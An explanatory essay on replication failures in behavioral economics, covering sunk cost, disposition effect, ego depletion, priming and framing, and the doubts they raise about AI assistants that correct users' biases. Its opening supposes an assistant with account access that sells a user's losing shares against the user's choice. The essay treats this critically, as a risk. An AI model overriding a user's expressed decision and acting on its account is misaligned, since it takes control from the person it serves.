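# Replication failures in behavioral economics and the risk of AI assistants that correct biases

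## What a bias is, and how a study of one is checked

Behavioral economics studies how people choose in practice and compares their choices with what theories of rational choice recommend. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of correctness. Psychologists and economists have been naming such biases for five decades, and since the early 2010s other researchers have repeated many of the experiments behind them. Some results replicated in full, some were smaller, and some did not replicate. Software that advises people or acts for them can now compare a user's choice with the list of biases and treat a match as an error. A bias-correcting assistant is an AI system that discounts, counters or replaces a choice on those grounds. It overrides the user if it acts against the choice the user has expressed.

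### A losing stock

Suppose someone buys shares at $50 and keeps them after the price falls to $30. An AI assistant with access to the account classifies this as the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of letting money that can't be recovered influence later decisions, and sells the shares. This is already technically possible. In May 2026 Robinhood, an American retail brokerage, began letting AI agents trade stocks for its customers, who can cap the agent's spending and approve its trades, according to Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks*. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* adds that customers are notified of every trade but remain liable even for trades the agent makes without asking. Robinhood's sample prompts concern rebalancing and risk, so an agent that sells to correct a bias is still hypothetical.

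The reasoning behind the sale depends on three claims: that the sunk cost effect exists at about the size the assistant assumes, that it is driving this owner's choice now, and that it is a mistake by a standard the owner accepts. Any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The classic field evidence on whether the sunk cost effect exists, and how large it is, comes from Arkes and Blumer (1985), who gave randomly chosen buyers of season theater tickets a discount of $2 or $7 and reported that these buyers went to fewer plays. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that a higher price may also have suggested better plays. To remove this problem, they ran an online experiment in which 1,806 people each paid a randomly drawn price of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a task of counting zeros. Participants saw the range of prices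 beforehand, so the price they drew gave them no information about quality. Paying $2 more kept people at the task 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes, which is a very small effect (0.09 of a standard deviation). The same researchers then varied how long YouTube viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement, across 11,328 videos. Longer waits did not increase the time people spent on the videos overall, partly because more people left before the video began.

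Investment decisions are closer to the shares example, and there the sunk cost effect has even reversed. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) had participants make a first investment and then decide whether to invest more. The larger the first investment, the less likely people were to continue. The textbook bias did appear when the same researchers posed hypothetical scenarios. An assistant built on the textbook scenarios would have been wrong about the direction of the effect in the investment task.

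An effect that is well established on average may still be absent in a given person. If the times in the zero-counting task followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had paid the extra $2 would outlast a randomly chosen person who hadn't paid it only 52 or 53 times in 100. Finance researchers have a more exact name for what the shareholder is doing, the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and hold those that have lost. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 34% of 237 financial professionals showed it, so an assistant that presumed it in all of them would have been wrong about two out of three. *Up Close and Personal* (Dhar and Zhu, 2006) found that, among customers of a large discount brokerage, the effect was weaker in wealthier people, people with professional occupations and frequent traders.

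Calling a behavior a bias also requires a standard for how people should decide. Arkes and Blumer's standard is that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions." McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to sunk costs is rational in a broad range of situations, because past spending carries information, reputations are at stake, or money and time are limited. For instance, a firm known for dropping projects halfway may struggle to find partners, and someone who has spent most of a budget on one project may be unable to start another. An article from the business school IESE presents a different defense, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie. They argue that people often have no complete ranking of their options, and that sticking with a choice is a reasonable way to stay consistent. These arguments don't prove that the shareholder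 is right to hold, but they do mean that the assistant cannot identify a mistake from the behavior alone.

### Where the list of biases came from

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the research program behind the list. Their paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) proposed that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman called these rules "quite useful" in general but wrote that they sometimes lead to severe, systematic errors. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants believed the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given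 new evidence, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times higher in the first condition. Participants in both conditions gave essentially the same answers, because they judged by how closely each sketch resembled an engineer and ignored how many engineers the group held.

The correct answer there follows from a theorem if the sketches are taken to be random draws. Choices about money rarely have so firm a standard, and the program turned to them next. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more sharply. If the reference point is the purchase price, selling something for $30 that cost $50 means accepting a loss, which is one explanation of why people hold on to it. The economist Richard Thaler brought the work into economics, notably through the "Anomalies" columns in the *Journal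 of Economic Perspectives*. Kahneman gave a Nobel lecture on the joint research in December 2002, and Thaler received the economics prize in 2017. By then governments were using nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) had also brought the biases to a mass readership, organizing them around a contrast between intuitive and deliberate thought.

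In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also reported that experienced research psychologists trusted small samples too much and "grossly overestimated the replicability" of results from them. The field was slow to apply this warning to its own research.

### Why published effects run large

Researchers usually express an effect size as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. They usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. By the common convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least as big as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time when no real effect exists. Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size.

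Suppose the true effect is d = 0.1 and an experiment has 20 people in each of two groups. The standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect, is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32. An estimate is significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, which here means 0.64 or more. An accurate estimate, near 0.1, therefore can't be significant. If journals print only significant results, every printed estimate will be at least six times too large, even if no one cheated.

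*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives a way to calculate a study's power, how much significant results exaggerate the effect on average, and the share of them that point in the wrong direction. With 20 people per group, that share is about one in five. Larger samples improve these figures, but slowly.

| People per group (true d = 0.1) | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average exaggeration if significant |
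|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6% | nearly 8 times |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 1,570 | 0.036 | 0.07 | 80% | 1.12 times |

*Statistics and the crisis of scientific replication* (Gelman, 2014) graphs the situation in the top row, with the caption "This is what 'power = 0.06' looks like. Get used to it." Even a sample of thousands can be too small. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people which reported that the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among very attractive parents. Most known influences on the sex ratio change that share by about one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from that sample would overstate it about eightfold on average.

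The calculation needs the true effect as an input, which nobody knows. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman now sees the value of these figures as largely rhetorical and would not use the method in practice, although the 2014 paper strongly recommended it. The objection is fair in that the table cannot show that any particular published effect is inflated. It still shows how selection affects small studies of small effects.

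It also suggests that biases with large effects are the least worrying, because a small study can detect a large effect without exaggerating it much. Thaler and Alex Imas, in Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, report that loss aversion, the endowment effect (people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it) and other classic findings replicate well. They credit this partly to the size of the effects, with selling prices about twice buying prices. Thaler is not a neutral judge of the field, but this explanation fits the arithmetic. He and Imas also say they know of no published laboratory finding that failed merely because someone raised the stakes or left the laboratory, though the sunk cost results are in some tension with that claim.

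### Guarding against inflation

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Preregistration counters it, and also discourages researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, by fixing the hypothesis, sample and analysis in a dated record before anyone sees the data. In the zero-counting experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues registered a one-sided hypothesis that higher prices lengthen play. Their main analysis gave p = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Adjusting for demographics gave 0.044, dropping people who failed comprehension checks gave 0.027, and doing both gave 0.023. A researcher free to choose among these analyses afterwards could have reported a statistically significant result.

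In a many-laboratory replication, teams in different places run the same protocol and pool all their results, including null ones. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a crowdsourced catalogue that its editors have not fully validated, lists a typical case. A 1998 paper reported that people who had thought about professors scored 13 percentage points better on a trivia test than those who had thought about soccer hooligans. More than twenty laboratories, with 4,493 participants who met the criteria, found a pooled difference of 0.02 points.

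A meta-analysis combines many studies of one question into a single estimate. Selective reporting in those studies can distort the estimate, so analysts look for signs of it. *A meta-analysis of disposition effect experiments* (Cheung, 2024) found that participants were around 10% more willing to sell winners than losers, with little evidence of selective reporting. Treatments meant to reduce the bias appeared to shrink it by half a standard deviation, but the signs of selective reporting were stronger for that result. The evidence for the bias is therefore more reliable than the evidence for the treatments, which is a concern for anyone building an assistant to correct it.

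### Failed replications and proven errors

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 psychology studies (reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*). Significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects were on average half as large. According to Nosek and Errington's *What is replication?* (2020), a repeat can fail because the original was a false positive, because the repeat was a false negative, or because the effect is real but depends on a condition nobody had noticed. A failure alone therefore doesn't show that the original finding was false. Their example of a hidden condition is Otto Loewi's demonstration that a nerve can slow a frog's heart by releasing a chemical. Loewi and others later failed to repeat it, until someone realized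 that the first experiment had used winter frogs and the failed ones had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond much less.

False negatives are easy to produce. If the true effect is d = 0.1, a replication with 20 people per group will miss it 94 times in 100. The rule on the research-methods blog Data Colada is therefore that an inconclusive result isn't enough to call a replication failed, and the new data must positively support the absence of a detectable effect. The trivia-test replication comes much closer to meeting that standard than any single small replication could. A failed replication should always lower confidence in the effect. An assistant that keeps correcting people for an effect after several large replications have failed is assuming that the effect depends on a condition nobody has found.

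Even some of the best evidence of a costly habit can leave doubt about whether the habit is a mistake. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, examined 10,000 brokerage accounts and found a strong preference for selling winners, which later returns did not justify and which raised the tax bill on taxable holdings. Yet Ignatius (1999), summarizing the study, notes that investors may hold losers because they expect them to recover. That expectation has some basis, since Thaler and Werner De Bondt found that long-term losing stocks went on to beat long-term winners. Others quickly confirmed the finding, but economists still dispute whether such stocks are underpriced or riskier. If they are underpriced, an owner who holds may be getting a bargain, and if they are riskier, holding is partly a matter of taste for risk.

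The experiments in Cheung's meta-analysis avoid this difficulty because they use settings designed so that selling winners and keeping losers is a mistake. In a brokerage account, it may not be. The cause of this behavior also matters. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* traces it mainly to professionals who revised their beliefs too little after news about an asset. Better information might help such an investor, but it would do little for one who understands the news and prefers the gamble. The two look the same in trading records, which show only that each has kept a losing stock.

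## Replications across many laboratories: ego depletion and priming

Anyone building a bias-correcting assistant has to take most of the list of biases on trust, because nobody can rerun every experiment behind it. How much trust is reasonable depends on how often published findings replicate. Several large projects have measured this for psychology, economics and neighboring fields. In others, dozens of laboratories tested a single claim. Two of the claims tested this way, ego depletion and behavioral priming, had seemed secure enough for textbooks and bestsellers. Ego depletion is the claim that exerting self-control on one task weakens it on the next. Behavioral priming is the claim that incidental words or images change later behavior without the person noticing.

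### The overall record

The 2015 psychology project repeated 100 studies from three journals, and 36% of the repeats gave significant results. About half of the findings from cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those from social psychology, the field that produced both ego depletion and behavioral priming. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. Eleven of them (61%) gave a significant result in the original direction, a higher rate than in psychology. The effects in the repeats averaged about two-thirds of their original size. With only 18 experiments, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison with psychology is uncertain.

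*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) was a much larger project. It retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not used. For 49.3% of the papers, the retest gave a significant result with the original pattern. This figure counts a paper with three claims, one of which replicated, as a third of a success. Counting every claim separately gives 55.1%. About 40% of the papers showed no significant effect when retested, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

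Tyner and colleagues also found that the median effect, measured as a correlation (r), fell from 0.25 to 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an experiment with two equal groups, this is equivalent to d falling from about 0.52 to 0.20. At d = 0.20, a randomly chosen person who received the treatment scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time.

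In psychology, 49.0% of 58 papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11. In economics, including finance, 42.5% of 24 papers replicated, and the median fell from 0.28 to 0.13. Economics therefore no longer appears to replicate better than psychology, although 24 papers are too few to show that it replicates worse. The differences among the six disciplines could easily be due to chance. The project included quantitative claims of any kind, so neither figure is a replication rate for behavioral economics in particular.

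Tyner and colleagues report that their replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size, but the true effects are probably smaller than those originally reported. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study with the project's median sample of 545 people will reach significance only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably missed small but real effects. The project also retested only positive results, which made failures more likely.

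### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication to their data, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Part of the spread arises because some definitions could not be applied to every paper, but most of it comes from differences in the definitions' criteria.

Suppose an original study of 206 people reports a correlation of 0.30 and a repeat with 545 people finds 0.15. The repeat succeeds by the usual definition because its result is statistically significant. It also succeeds by the most generous definition, which requires only that the combined estimate from both studies be significant. The 74.8% came from that definition, which was very unlikely to give a low figure because every original study in the pool was positive. The strictest definition requires the original estimate to lie inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval,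 the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data. Here that range is about 0.07 to 0.23, so the repeat fails even though it confirmed that an effect exists. It would also fail if the new effect were much larger than the old one.

A less strict definition, called "small telescopes", counts a replication as a failure only if it shows the effect is so small that the original study would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. About 69% of papers passed. When the replication teams gave their own opinion instead of applying a rule, they almost always agreed with the significance test.

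Which definition of replication matters depends on how the finding will be used. If an assistant discounts a user's choice by a fixed amount taken from a published effect, the size of that effect has to be right, and the stricter measures are the relevant ones. If the assistant only asks whether the user has considered something, it is enough that the effect exists. Tyner and colleagues write that the problem is "not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." A single replication result does not worry them much, since confidence in a claim should come from many studies over time.

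### Ego depletion before the large replications

Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice introduced ego depletion in 1998. In their best-known experiment, 67 hungry students took part in what they thought was a taste test, in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. Everyone then worked on geometric tracing puzzles, not knowing that they had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the cookie eaters after about 19, while a group that had skipped the food stage lasted about 21. The researchers concluded that self-control draws on a limited resource, and that resisting the cookies had used some of it up.

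Hundreds of experiments copied the two-step design, in which one task was meant to use up self-control and a second measured what was left. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes an early meta-analysis of 83 studies with 198 tests. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* reports its average effect as d = 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.67. This narrow interval reflects only random error and does not account for studies that researchers never published. When Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalyzed the data and allowed for publication bias and the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they could not distinguish the average from zero. A later meta-analysis by Carter's team found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardized test.

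A statistical correction can't settle the question, since it depends on assumptions about which studies are missing. Martin Hagger, who had led the early meta-analysis, therefore organized a direct test with Nikos Chatzisarantis. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) pooled data from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the tasks, which came from a 2014 experiment by Chandra Sripada, Daniel Kessler and John Jonides. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a button at every "e", except that the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the key for the odd one out, which is harder when the digit's position conflicts with its value (as in 112, where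 the 2 is in third place).

The pooled effect was d = 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) reports that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect. Only three found an effect that differed significantly from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Restricting the analysis to English-speaking laboratories raised the estimate to 0.14, still a small fraction of 0.62. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, which used data from a separate multi-laboratory project, Many Labs 3, also failed to find ego depletion.

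### Whether the tasks depleted anyone

Baumeister and his frequent collaborator Kathleen Vohs answered that the 2016 participants had never had an impulse to resist. In earlier versions of the letter task, people first crossed out every "e" for a while, so the new rule forced them to break a habit. The 2016 version left out that stage. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, noted that the earlier task also used text that was hard to read, so the 2016 version kept only one of three demanding features. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that participants still had to suppress an urge to respond quickly to any "e", that others had used the task without the habit stage, and that many experiments reporting depletion had been just as short, though they accepted that duration might matter.

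Two projects then tried other tasks. Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The depleting task was the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink while ignoring the word's meaning (such as "red" in blue ink). Participants then did the antisaccade task, in which people look away from a sudden flash instead of toward it. The effect was small but significant (d = 0.10), and rose to 0.16 without the participants who might have been responding at random.

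The organizer of the largest test had every reason to want the theory to get a fair chance. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked specialists in ego depletion to propose tasks and let the participating laboratories judge which would work. Sixteen laboratories gave people five minutes to write a story about a recent trip, and half of the writers had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone then guessed the answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. Twenty other laboratories used the letter task on paper, with the habit stage restored, followed by tracing puzzles, most of them unsolvable.

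Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also registered a rival prediction of about 0.30, roughly halfway between the early meta-analysis and the 2016 result. The data were 4.4 times more likely under no effect than under that prediction. In the laboratories that used the puzzle task, the depleted group gave up significantly sooner, but by 27 seconds out of about 17 minutes. In 1998, the gap between radish eaters and cookie eaters was more than 10 minutes.

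The registered rules had excluded 30% of the participants, far more than the organizers expected. Including everyone gave a significant effect of 0.08. Baumeister regards this as a successful replication that a journal editor had the team bury in an online supplement. However, the published abstract reports the result and correctly labels it exploratory, since the team decided on that analysis after seeing how many people the rules excluded. The difference between 0.06 and 0.08 also matters very little in practice.

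Vohs and colleagues also asked participants how the first task had felt, and the answers explain why the argument continued. People in the depletion group rated their task as much harder and more effortful. In the writing laboratories this difference was very large (d = 3.09), but the effect on the watermelon questions was only 0.01. If effort depletes self-control, the manipulation worked but the predicted effect did not appear. However, the groups differed much less in how tired they felt, with averages of 3.29 and 2.89 on a seven-point scale. If ego depletion requires tiredness, five minutes of awkward writing may not have made people tired enough.

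Defenders of the theory cite the larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because the experimenters could randomly assign the tasks but not the fatigue, and people who tire easily may differ in many other ways. Participants also rated their fatigue after finishing the second task, so their performance on it may have affected their ratings.

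Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, also object to the second task. They see no reason why guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon should require self-control. The scoring rewards answers close to those of an earlier sample, whether or not they are correct, and clinicians designed the test largely to help identify conditions such as dementia. They add that crossing out letters for a quarter of an hour is boring, and that coping with boredom may have depleted the comparison group too. The objection to the watermelon questions is persuasive, so the 0.01 is weak evidence about self-control. The point about boredom is harder to accept without a separate test, since it could explain away a null result from almost any experiment with a dull comparison task.

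### A longer task and a larger effect

Later evidence gave some support to the argument about duration. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people do a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a Go/No-Go task, in which people respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 participants, in laboratories and online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples beyond chance.

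| Test | First task | Second task | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | Responding to some letters and not others | Finding the odd digit | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Stroop | Antisaccade | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Letter-crossing or restricted writing | Tracing puzzles or estimation questions | 3,531 | 0.06 |
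| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Antisaccade, 30–40 minutes | Go/No-Go | 2,078 | 0.31–0.35 |

Chance can't explain the gap between the last row and the others. The intervals from 2016 and from Vohs and colleagues have upper limits of 0.15 and 0.14, less than half the 2025 effect. Some difference in procedure must have caused the gap. The length and intensity of the first task are the obvious candidates, although the second task also changed.

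In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister takes the result as vindication and argues that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He points to hundreds of significant results in its favor and almost none against it, some successful preregistered studies, evidence from outside the laboratory, and two complete and two partial successes in multi-laboratory tests. He thinks most failed replications don't count against the theory because the experimenters never depleted their participants. He says the 2016 team rejected the procedures he suggested because it wanted something fast that computers could administer.

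His strongest-sounding argument is that almost all the findings point the same way. If the positive findings were luck, he writes, there should be as many lucky findings in the other direction. This would be right if researchers published whatever they found. But researchers who expect self-control to weaken have good reason to doubt an experiment in which it improved, and to leave it unpublished or try another analysis. Such selection produces hundreds of findings on one side and almost none on the other even if the true effect is zero, and reanalyses of the early literature found signs of it. The 2025 result also undercuts part of his complaint. It came from the kind of standardized task that people can do online, so the earlier tests did not fail because they were run on computers.

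Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on the theory and took part in the 2021 test, accepts the new finding but doesn't think it vindicates ego depletion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls the result about as convincing as psychology gets, but argues that it shows mental fatigue, which researchers had studied for a century before anyone proposed ego depletion. The original theory said that a few minutes of resisting temptation would drain a special resource, whereas theories of fatigue generally say that tired people become less willing to make an effort, rather than unable to. The two sides are closer on the facts than their papers' titles suggest, since Baumeister himself now describes ego depletion as "a kind of fatigue" and says that depleted people can still perform well if someone gives them a good incentive.

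The 2025 study supports the claim that long and intense mental effort makes people somewhat worse at holding back a response soon afterwards. It does not vindicate the more than 1,000 older studies, most of which used brief tasks to draw conclusions about impulse buying, prejudice, decision-making and much else. Inzlicht thinks researchers need to test each of those claims afresh, with about 320 participants per experiment. An assistant that delays a purchase because its user has just spent ten minutes comparing hotels would be relying on the discredited claim that brief effort weakens self-control. It would have better grounds to expect tiredness if the user had worked hard all day, but pressing a key too quickly in an experiment is weak evidence that a tired person will buy the wrong thing.

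The evidence from outside the laboratory has the same limit. Baumeister and Inzlicht both cite doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics and hospital staff who wash their hands less as a shift wears on. These behaviors change with hours worked, but other things also change over a shift. In the most famous case, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the approval rate recovered after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect the order of cases rather than the judges' mental state.

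### From recognizing words to changing behavior

The word "priming" covers two bodies of research with very different replication records. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people pairs of letter strings and asked whether both were real words. People answered about 85 milliseconds faster for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated ones. Researchers have reproduced this effect many times, partly because of the design. Each participant responds to many pairs, so experimenters can compare the same person's responses to related and unrelated words, and the effect occurs within a second on a task that uses those words directly.

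The claim behind behavioral priming is much bolder. The prime is supposed to influence a different activity, often minutes later, and the experimenter usually measures each person only once. The best-known example is in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996). Students rearranged scrambled words into sentences. For half of them, the words included some that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "wrinkle" and "bingo". As the students left, someone with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk down a corridor just under 10 meters long. Those who had seen the words about old age took about 8.3 seconds and the others 7.3. A second experiment gave nearly the same result, and each experiment had 30 participants.

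Stéphane Doyen, Olivier Klein, Cora-Lise Pichon and Axel Cleeremans (2012), in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?*, repeated the study with 120 participants and timed them with infrared beams. The words about old age made no difference to walking speed. In another experiment, they led half of the experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slowly and the other half to expect them to walk fast. According to the beams, primed participants walked more slowly only when their experimenter expected them to, apparently because something in the experimenter's behavior influenced them. Bargh objected to details of the procedure and said that his own experimenters had not known which words each student received. The second experiment therefore shows that experimenters' expectations can produce a result like the one from 1996, but not that they did so in the original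 study.

Money priming also failed to replicate. Eugene Caruso, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported in 2013 that a faint picture of banknotes behind on-screen instructions made people more favorable to the existing social system. The effect was large (d = 0.80), but the study had only 30 participants. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. In the same sessions, participants showed a strong anchoring effect, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it, so they weren't simply inattentive. The trivia-test claim about professors also failed to replicate.

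Meta-analyses of the published studies give more favorable results. Wenhao Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37. They then applied corrections for publication bias. One common type of correction estimates how much more likely journals are to publish significant results than null ones, and gives extra weight to the kinds of results that seem to be missing. The corrections barely changed the average, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the effect was stable.

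Direct replications are evidence against that conclusion. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of priming findings. Twelve of the 18 that involved an author of the original paper succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was 0.002. Original authors may know how to run the procedure properly, or they may bring the same expectations and flexible analysis that produced the first result. Either way, the designer of an assistant can't use an effect that appears only when its discoverers take part.

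Meta-analyses and multi-laboratory replications also disagree on effects other than priming. Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson (2020) compared the two for the same 15 effects. The meta-analytic estimates were almost three times as large on average, and the usual corrections for bias did not eliminate the difference. A correction for unpublished studies cannot easily account for researchers having tried several analyses on the studies they did publish. For ego depletion, the estimated effect size was 0.62 in the early meta-analysis and 0.04 in the first multi-laboratory test. When the two disagree, the preregistered replications deserve more weight than the meta-analyses.

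### Kahneman's change of mind

Daniel Kahneman had done more than anyone else to publicize these findings. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he spent much of a chapter on priming, including the corridor experiment and several studies of money, and told readers that "disbelief is not an option." In September 2012, less than a year after the book was published, he was worried enough to write an open letter to researchers in the field. He described himself as a believer but saw "a train wreck looming", and urged leading laboratories to form a chain in which each would repeat another's results with larger samples.

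In 2017 Ulrich Schimmack, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan published an analysis of the studies in that chapter and argued that the samples were far too small to support so many significant results. Kahneman replied in a comment on their blog. "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies," he wrote, and he acknowledged the irony, since his earliest work with Tversky was about people who trust small samples too much. He accepted that priming effects could not be as large or as robust as the chapter suggested, but he did not give up on priming altogether and said he would be happy to see each study repeated with a large sample.

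His mistake is easy to repeat, because each study had passed peer review and together they seemed to support one another. A dozen small experiments that all find a significant effect are less reassuring than they appear. If each has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all twelve succeed is about one in two million, so a perfect record from such weak studies is evidence that somebody left out the failures.

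### What a pooled result leaves open

When dozens of laboratories run one protocol and find no effect, they learn a great deal about that protocol, but not necessarily whether it produced the state of mind that the theory is about. A check on the manipulation can help, as the effort ratings did in the test by Vohs and colleagues, but only if the researchers decide beforehand which rating counts and how large a difference they need. Otherwise a defender can always infer from the missing effect that the manipulation failed, and no result could count against the theory. In priming studies, asking people whether a word made them think of old age would spoil an effect that is supposed to go unnoticed. Researchers could instead test whether people have become quicker to recognize other words about old age, using the robust kind of priming as a check.

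A null result from one protocol also doesn't rule out an effect under another. The longer task used in 2025 produced an effect where shorter ones had produced almost none, and some untried version of the corridor experiment might do the same. But defending a theory this way narrows it. If ego depletion follows half an hour of intense work rather than five minutes of restraint, it applies to far fewer moments in anyone's day. The participants are also a narrow group. In the test by Vohs and colleagues, their average age was 21, and 23 of the 36 laboratories were in the United States.

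A successful replication can still leave the meaning of a result in doubt, because it repeats any flaws in the original measure. The tracing puzzles have been a standard test of self-control since 1998, and experimenters count giving up early as a failure of self-control. But Englert and Bertrams point out that most of the puzzles cannot be solved, and that a person who realizes this does better to stop.

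## Repeated tests of framing, anchoring and other classic choice problems

Many of the best-known findings in behavioral economics come from written problems that take a minute or two to answer. These are easier to repeat than an experiment involving a walk down a corridor, because the wording is nearly the whole procedure. Researchers have rerun many of them, some on thousands of people at once. Most of the famous problems produced the original pattern again, though often more weakly, and several other findings disappeared.

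### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs, assuming that the estimates of their effects were exact. A group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and a group of 155 read them described as deaths.

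| Version | Sure program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that none will (28%) |
| Loss | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that all 600 will (78%) |

If a program saves 200 of the 600, the other 400 die, so A has the same outcome as C, and B the same as D. A framing effect is a change in choice when the same options are described differently, and here it was very large. Prospect theory explains it by assuming that each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for sure. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds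 chance of 600 deaths seems better than a certain 400.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first Many Labs project, gave the Asian disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The researchers substituted each participant's own country for the United States and dropped the word "Asian". The effect was d = 0.60, about half the original 1.13, and significant in 31 of the 36 samples. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* was collected in 42 countries during the pandemic. In it, 66% of people chose the sure program when they read about lives saved, and 37% did when they read about deaths. The figures were 64% and 29% in Austria, and 54% and 35% in the Czech Republic. *Online panels in social science research* found that about a quarter of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had seen the problem before, and that the effect was no smaller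 among them.

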